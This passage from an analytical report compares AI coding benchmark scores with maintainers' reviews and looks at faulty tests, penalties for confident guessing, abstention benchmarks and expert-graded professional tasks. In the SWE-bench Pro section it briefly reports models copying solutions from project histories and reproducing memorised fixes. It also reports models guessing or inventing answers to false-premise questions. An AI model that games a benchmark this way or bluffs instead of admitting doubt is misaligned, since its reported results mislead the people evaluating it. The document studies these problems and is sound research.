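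In practice *f* is probably above zero. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. These were ordinary merges, not blinded reviews, but they show that code a person has accepted doesn't always work as claimed.

The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%. A raw 34% would become 62% at the low end of that interval and 42% at the high end. METR's reported error margins don't include this uncertainty.

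After the adjustment, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than merge rates (standard error 2.7), down from 34.9 points before it. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an adjusted merge rate of about 33%. A gap appeared in all three projects.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, about 85% of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

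The gap looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests grade its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. These figures are less reliable than the percentages. Most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, so METR has to extend a fitted curve beyond most of the data to find the 50% point. At that distance, a modest difference in success rate becomes a large difference in minutes.

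### Level and growth

The same data provide much weaker evidence about growth. The adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference also varies greatly with the choice of data, as METR's analyses show (standard errors in brackets).

| Data | Average gap, points | Slower growth of merge rate, points a year |
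|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The third row drops only GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark when it came out. GPT-5 was one of the later models and did much worse on code quality than the Claude models, so it lowered the end of the maintainers' trend line. Without it, merge rates rise 4.1 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 12.1, so the estimate is consistent with growth from 28 points slower to 20 points faster. In scikit-learn, the estimated growth is faster for merge rates than for test scores. METR therefore treats the evidence for slower growth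 as only suggestive.

Whether the tests overstated the pace of improvement also depends on the units. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 percentage points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18, but relative to their averages of 58% and 33%, the merge rate grew slightly faster. The study gives strong evidence that the tests overstated these models' ability, but no firm reason to think they overstated how fast the models improved.

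The reasons for rejection suggest that code quality may improve later than the ability to pass tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. In its 2025 study, METR had raised the possibility that softer goals such as code quality were improving at a similar pace to test performance while lagging behind it. However, two comparisons between models are limited evidence for this pattern.

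### One attempt and no feedback

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after feedback. The models also received little elicitation, which is work on prompts and tools to get the best out of a model. A sentence in the prompt about the project's style rules might have prevented some rejections, and a second attempt after feedback might have prevented others.

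This objection limits what we can infer from the gap about the models' potential, but it does less to support the usual reading of the score. A manager who sees 60% on SWE-bench Verified and expects the model to resolve 60% of the company's issues unaided would still be disappointed. If a short exchange with a reviewer closed most of the gap, it would take the reviewer's time, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

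The models in the study are also old by now, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a repeat with 2026 models, a benchmark of 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers. The maintainers also spelled out what a patch would need before they would merge it. Tests check the patch's behaviour, and model judges assess qualities such as readability against the maintainers' criteria. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any one of them scores zero (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

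In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores suggest that writing mergeable code was still difficult for leading models. Lu and colleagues haven't published the same patches' scores on tests of behaviour alone, so readers can't calculate how many patches passed those tests but weren't mergeable. The maintainers wrote down their standards in advance and didn't review each patch. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people measure code quality.

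In one of its tasks, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so tests of behaviour can miss the problem. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer anticipated this and made it a blocker, so here the score included a judgement about future maintenance.

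### Wrong data that passes every test

Tests can also accept work that is plainly wrong. Hua and colleagues describe this as the evaluated result being narrower than the required work product. Their clearest example is from APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark of software engineering tasks. The model receives a file of user records called users.csv and must write a script that uploads the file to a simulated cloud storage service, under a path containing the date.

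The task requires a working script and a stored file whose rows match users.csv. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives at the right path. None compares the stored rows with those in users.csv. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts: one uploads five dummy users, one uploads only the first row, and one scrambles every email address. All three passed all six tests. After the researchers added a single line comparing the rows with users.csv, all three failed and the reference solution still passed.

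They call this an evaluation gap because the task explicitly requires that file. Leaving out a requirement is not a mistake if it appears in neither the task nor the benchmark's stated claims. For example, a tool for assessing grant applicants might need a manager's sign-off in a real office, but if the benchmark was never said to cover sign-off, omitting it only limits what people can conclude from the score.

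Hua and colleagues then examined the tests of all 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE's integration category, where models connect business and cloud services. The tests compared everything that mattered with its source in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. In the last two groups, 13 tasks in all, a submission could alter the source data and still pass every test. Two researchers coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of them (Cohen's kappa = 0.73).

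They ran faulty scripts for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the others by reading the test code. In the second of these two, the model must archive records from a customer support system. A faulty script passes all 14 tests even though it never contacts the system, uploads a file with only column headings, and reports that it archived nothing.

Ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, such as one support ticket copied to another system, while 11 of the other 13 produce collections of records. Presumably the builders found it easy to compare one value and did not compare whole tables.

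The audit shows which errors would go unnoticed, but not how often models make them. A model attempting the task has no reason to scramble email addresses, and most passing submissions may well contain the right data. Detecting these errors also doesn't require judgement, since a program can compare two tables. The audit is evidence that the benchmark scored work only partially when a few extra lines of code would have allowed fuller scoring.

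### Correct solutions that fail

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

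In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. The tests for a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, come from a change that fixed three separate problems, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

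The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published result at the time was 80.9%. Some of the apparent slowdown near the top of the scale may therefore have come from the faulty tasks.

It is harder to say how much the faults lowered scores, because models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Since bad tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, the scores could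 be too high or too low overall.

These faults also matter for the comparison with maintainers. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random, so the tests may have rejected valid patches more often than it suggests. Suppose models had written a patch as good as the human one for every faulty task that OpenAI identified, and the tests had rejected them all. If those tasks were as common in the three projects as in the whole benchmark, the adjusted merge rate would rise by about 16 points, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8.

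In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, both starting from 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

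Most of the faults again penalised correct work, because the tests were too strict or the instructions left out what the tests required. But some tests covered too little and would let an incomplete fix pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers, who often gave a task several labels, put 9.4% there. Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so even if every task it failed was broken, it must have passed more than a quarter of the 200 broken ones.

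Models achieved some of these passes by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

In May 2026, Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, had a model judge assess solutions to 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve estimated that the tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If a model correctly solves a share *t* of the tasks, its expected score at those rates is 0.76*t* + 0.085(1 − *t*), or 0.085 + 0.675*t*.

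At these rates, a model that solves 20% of the tasks scores 22%, and one that solves 80% scores 62.5%. The benchmark slightly overstates the ability of weak models and badly understates that of strong ones. A real gain of 60 points appears as about 40, so a flawed checkable benchmark can understate growth. The rates can't apply to every model, though, since even a perfect one would score only 76%, less than the 80.3% that OpenAI reports. The small sample, the use of a model to decide what was correct, and Datacurve's commercial interest are also reasons for caution.

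Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from graders answering different questions. OpenAI and Datacurve checked whether code solves the stated problem, and found that the tests often reject code that does. Maintainers judge whether they would take the code into their project, and the tests pass code that they would turn down.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Outside software, the simplest version of this comparison is to give a model the same questions twice, once with answer options and once without. With options, a model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. If it knows 60% of the answers, it will score about 70%.

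If this model scored 50% without the options, guessing would account for ten of the 20 points lost. The other ten could be lost because the model can pick out right answers that it can't produce, because it can eliminate wrong options, or because the grader rejects unusual wording. Only the first two of these causes would mean that multiple choice had overstated the model's ability.

Guessing also makes measured gains smaller, even though it raises scores. When *k* rises from 40% to 60%, the multiple-choice score rises from 55% to 70%, a gain of 15 points instead of 20. Multiple choice would overstate growth in points only if models were also getting better at exploiting the options, beyond what they learn about the subject.

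There is some evidence of fast progress on tests without answer options. *Watson & Holmes*, the benchmark built on a detective board game, presents each case piece by piece and asks for free-text answers. These are marked by an automatic grader that the researchers validated against human assessors. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. Around half of the gain came with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

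These results are evidence against the idea that rapid gains in reasoning depend on having options to choose from, though they don't isolate the effect of the format because nobody answered the same cases as multiple-choice questions. Without options, the solver of a detective story has to produce the answer. The grader can still compare it with the solution the writer fixed in advance, but the cargo-bike memo has no such solution.

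### Issues that never had tests

All the software in these comparisons had tests from the start. METR chose issues for which the original author had written tests, SWE-bench can include only tasks with tests, and every APEX-SWE task comes with its own. Researchers can't compare two graders on work that only one can grade. The studies therefore measure partial scoring, one of the three routes to bias, but can't measure exclusion. In terms of the formula for the selection effect, they show that tests can misstate *V*, the success rate on checkable tasks, but they don't estimate *O*, the success rate on open-ended ones.

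Issues with tests may also differ from other issues. METR suspects they are more clearly scoped, since someone could say in advance what the code should do. Maintainers also deal with confusing documentation, requests for features that may not belong in the project, and designs that have become hard to extend. Models might do worse on these issues because nobody has defined success, or better because many solutions would be acceptable.

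Maintainers could check whether models do equally well on issues with and without tests by reviewing models' patches for a random sample of a project's issues. The same people would grade both groups by the same standard, which would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the grader. If they accepted patches equally often in both groups, a benchmark graded by maintainers could leave out the untested issues without losing accuracy.

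## What right-or-wrong scoring does to doubt, abstention and premature conclusions

In the studies of code, tests mostly failed to detect poor judgement, such as duplicating an existing function. A scoring rule can also reward poor judgement, which is worse because a model with bad habits then ranks above one without them. The best-studied example is the scoring of doubt. A model that finds the evidence insufficient should say so or ask for more.

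Suppose a benchmark builder uses the cargo-bike folder to ask how fast the Danish market grew last year, and takes the correct answer from one of the two conflicting reports. A model that picks a report at random gets the point half the time, while one that points out the disagreement and asks for the underlying data gets nothing, even though a careful board would prefer its answer.

### Why guessing pays

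Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

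The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

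Kalai and colleagues want each question to include its confidence threshold. Otherwise, how a cautious model ranks against a bold one may depend on an unstated penalty for wrong answers. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance tests, already announce such penalties, and the American SAT once did.

The fault lies in the scoring rule, not in checkability, because a program can subtract three points for a wrong answer as easily as it can award one for a right answer.

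### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature prominently on leaderboards. Nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. Even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a fluent answer containing errors.

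Ten prominent benchmarks do not represent the whole field. In a well-known test of social bias, for instance, "I don't know" is often the answer marked correct. Abstaining would also make little sense on some of the ten. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model can write text that follows rules such as avoiding commas, which requires no obscure facts.

Developers don't necessarily give in to an incentive to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower. Most of the researchers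 behind the argument worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing its models' errors to other people's benchmarks, but the algebra is valid regardless.

The same article reports an experiment with four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions first in the ordinary way and then with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives each model's score with no penalty for errors and with a penalty of one point. The difference between those two scores is the share of wrong answers, so the other figures in the table can be calculated from them (percentages, subject to rounding).

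| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell for all four, so they would all score worse on an ordinary leaderboard. Per hundred questions, Gemini 3 Pro lost ten right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Right-or-wrong scoring can therefore understate progress when a model gets better at judging when to abstain.

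The ranking can change too. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty it scores 0.07, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.05 and Grok 4 at 0.02. Kalai and colleagues caution that they used default settings and did not design a controlled comparison between models.

They then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. With a one-point penalty for errors, this alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so these models could abstain more when told the penalty. Without the check, though, all four models still answered too often at penalties of three and nine points, where their scores were negative and they would have done better by never answering.

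With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers used a different procedure there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

### Questions with something wrong with them

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a model needs to abstain only when it doesn't know that answer. Other questions rest on a false assumption. Someone at the bike company might ask what a shop inside the Aarhus warehouse would earn, unaware that the draft lease forbids retail sales. A model could be very confident in its estimate and still be wrong to give it.

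*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that judging whether an answer is likely to be wrong and recognizing an unanswerable question are separate skills. It sorts questions into those the model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly and those that are unanswerable, and finds that confidence in the answer doesn't also identify the unanswerable ones. A penalty for errors therefore encourages caution about weak answers, but it may do little for a model that can't recognize what is wrong with the question.

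*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this second skill with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and some lack a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary benchmark problems. They also included answerable questions to identify models that decline to answer too often.

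The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Scores ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning made it more accurate still, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's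 o1 showed no clear pattern when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

The most direct evidence about checkable rewards comes from Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the models learned from example answers and from preferences between answers. It then got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that pass an automatic check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this clear-cut reward favours definite answers. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in the first stage, before this reward was introduced, so it can't be the whole cause.

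Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning text but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without causing many more refusals of answerable questions. At least some of the failure to abstain therefore comes from not acting on doubt, and instructions can reduce it.

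The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer results come from smaller tests. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions with false premises about Islamic law. GPT-5 and Grok 4 accepted between 18% and 25% of them. The field is specialised, though, so a model may accept a false premise because it lacks the relevant legal knowledge.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary ones. Three comparable models invented answers at rates between about 7% and 26%. This spread suggests that training matters a good deal, which fits the finding that size alone doesn't help. Neither test covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, so it is uncertain how often those models accept a false premise.

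Reasoning training need not make models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the gain its title describes, and *EARS* (2026) describes a method that uses verifiable rewards to train models to abstain and to ask for what is missing. *EARS* also warns that artificially altered questions may not resemble the ones users ask. The gap is obvious when the first half of a mathematics problem has been deleted, but a document missing from a real folder is often harder to notice because nobody thought to include it.

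### Two research projects that ended too early

A long project gives a model many more chances to reach a conclusion before the evidence supports it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

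The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when data has shifted away from the assumptions of a model for tabular data. For each project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to rented GPUs.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found some minor results interesting. They still rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a six-point scale.

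Several of the errors were clearly errors of judgement. In both projects the agent misjudged how much evidence a conclusion needed. In the persona project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, after testing them on narrow or artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

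The agents also misjudged which criticisms mattered. The AI reviewers they consulted throughout raised many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents gave all the criticisms similar weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected it again.

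Other faults had little to do with judgement. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit, which a program could have checked, and one agent never used a paid review despite instructions to do so. The researchers disagree about whether the main failures reflect poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea.

These agents gave up attractive claims when the tests went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers, so the agents weren't bluffing like a model that makes up a birthday. The papers were full of doubt, and one reviewer complained of heavy hedging, yet the agents were too confident when they decided to abandon whole lines of research. Although the task was open-ended and graded by experts, it required a paper and didn't let the agents abstain, which the researchers think may have pushed them toward a negative result.

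Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of such projects would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and one that succeeded on 78% would still do so about one time in 20. The low scores and detailed logs provide more evidence than the count of failures alone, since neither paper came close to acceptance and the same mistakes appear in both. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a better dataset and used its whole budget in just over two days, but it again ran weak experiments and made no novel contribution.

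The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so some of the shortfall may be due to the deadline, although the agents left much of their budget unused.

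The study shows that an agent can do the checkable parts of a research project well and still fail at the project. It can't show that right-or-wrong scoring caused the failure, because it didn't compare models trained or selected under different scoring rules. It also didn't test earlier models on the same questions, apart from pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without reasoning, so it doesn't measure growth over time. In those pilot runs, the model skimmed the literature and produced worse papers, which suggests reasoning helped with this kind of work even though it had reduced abstention in AbstentionBench.

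### Judgement that can be checked

The abstention experiments show that some judgement can be checked. If a benchmark's builder knows that a question is defective, a grader can record whether the model noticed. *RPCBench* (2026) uses about 4,600 flawed requests for recommendations, some vague, some contradictory and some asking for information that the system doesn't have. It records whether each reply detects the flaw, and separately scores from 0 to 2 how well the reply deals with it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) simplifies the check by training a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format, so a program can find it by exact match.

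Forecasting extends this to questions that nobody can answer yet. The bike company could ask for the probability that it will sell 3,000 bikes in Denmark in its first year. When the year ends, a program can compare the forecast with the sales figures. The model cannot have memorised the answer, and a good forecast requires weighing the two growth estimates instead of choosing one.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the company reaches 3,000 and 0.49 if it falls short. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.30. Forecasters get the best expected score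 by stating their actual belief, and they get partial credit for partial confidence, which isn't possible when they can only answer or abstain.

Researchers can also test whether forecasts are calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to bring an umbrella. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration alongside accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

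A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a sound forecast can turn out wrong by chance. A benchmark builder therefore needs many questions and has to wait for the events. Using past events would be quicker, but the model may have read about what happened. If a forecast leads the board to decide against selling bikes in Denmark, the forecast may never get a score, because nobody learns how many the company would have sold there.

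Somebody also has to choose what to forecast. A model might predict first-year sales very well without detecting that the lease rules out the shop the plan depends on. The benchmark's builder could add a question about the lease, but then the builder would have found the problem for the model. The abstention datasets have the same limitation, since their builders knew where the flaws were. So do the two research projects, because the original authors supplied the questions.

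A benchmark could instead give the model the whole folder and ask which three questions the board should settle before it decides. No later event would show that the model had picked the right three. If the company entered Denmark and did well, that wouldn't show whether the lease deserved more attention than the competitors' prices. Someone who knows the business would have to judge the list.

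## Results on open-ended professional work, and whether checkable scores predict them

Judging the cargo-bike memo takes someone who knows the business, and since 2025 several organisations have built benchmarks that rely on this kind of judgement. The tasks come from professional work, and models produce documents, spreadsheets, designs or videos instead of short answers. The results are the most direct evidence about *O*, the success rate on open-ended tasks. The comparison of unit tests with maintainers' reviews could not provide such evidence.

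### GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each one. A task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's own deliverable, which took about seven hours on average to produce.

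For the 220 public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and rank unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes over an hour. Three graders assess each of three attempts per task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding is imperfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognisable styles.

The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable won or tied against the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 came first at launch with 47.6%, and GPT-5 reached 39.0%. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert preferred the model's version after all, and in most of the rest, the expert found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. If the sample is typical and everything that won or tied was usable,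 about 0.61 × 0.29 = 18% of GPT-5's work was unusable. A reviewer who asked only whether the work was good enough might therefore have passed about 80% of it, twice its score in the comparisons.

The expert graders also rewarded qualities that an answer key would not cover. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1 won more often and was strongest on formatting and layout. A grader that checked only facts might have ranked GPT-5 higher. It is less clear whether the experts were rewarding judgement or polish. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has disclosed little about how it kept graders from relying on superficial features. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults raised its win rate by five percentage points, so part of its deficit was easy to fix.

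Two experts grading the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Random grading would produce 50% agreement, so the experts were 20.8 points above chance and the automated grader was 15.7 points above it, about a quarter less. The automated grader also did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models, and OpenAI still recommends human grading.

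Disagreement between graders pulls scores toward 50%. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair is better and that each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. Two graders then agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which equals 0.708 when *e* is about 0.18. A model whose work is better in 20% of tasks would win 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 31% of comparisons, and a model whose work is better in 80% would win 69%. A 60-point gain would therefore appear as a 38-point gain, so human grading can understate growth, as faulty unit tests can. Some of the disagreement is presumably not error, though, because two boards might want different memos from the same folder.

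Scores have risen quickly since the original study, in which GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. This is good evidence that progress has extended beyond tasks with answer keys. However, OpenAI ran these evaluations of its own models, and Brand and Burnham couldn't establish how many judges graded the later evaluations.

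### Tests with much lower scores

Other benchmarks of professional work give a far less flattering picture. The table shows the best score on each at the date given.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Length of the work | Condition for success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 (220 public) | 7 hours on average | Experts find it at least as good as a human's | 84.9%, GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours on average | A model judge applies an expert's rubric | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
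| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours on average | Experts find it at least as good as a human's | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Several weeks | The work meets every criterion in a rubric | 3%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| GDPx | 206 | Up to 8 hours for the model | Pass-or-fail or continuous, depending on the domain | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 |

There is a strong case that the Remote Labor Index is realistic, because clients had paid freelancers an average of $600 per project for the work it includes. The projects include animating a set of earbuds and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Three experts compare the model's files with the freelancer's.

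The first models tested on the benchmark had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The builders later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. The improved setup still has limitations. One version runs on Linux, so models must use GIMP instead of Photoshop, and another steers them toward a video generator that garbles text.

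The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that scatters each project's relevant facts across thousands of emails, Slack messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Weaker models overlook whole files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. The best model's 3% is about three of the 91 tasks.

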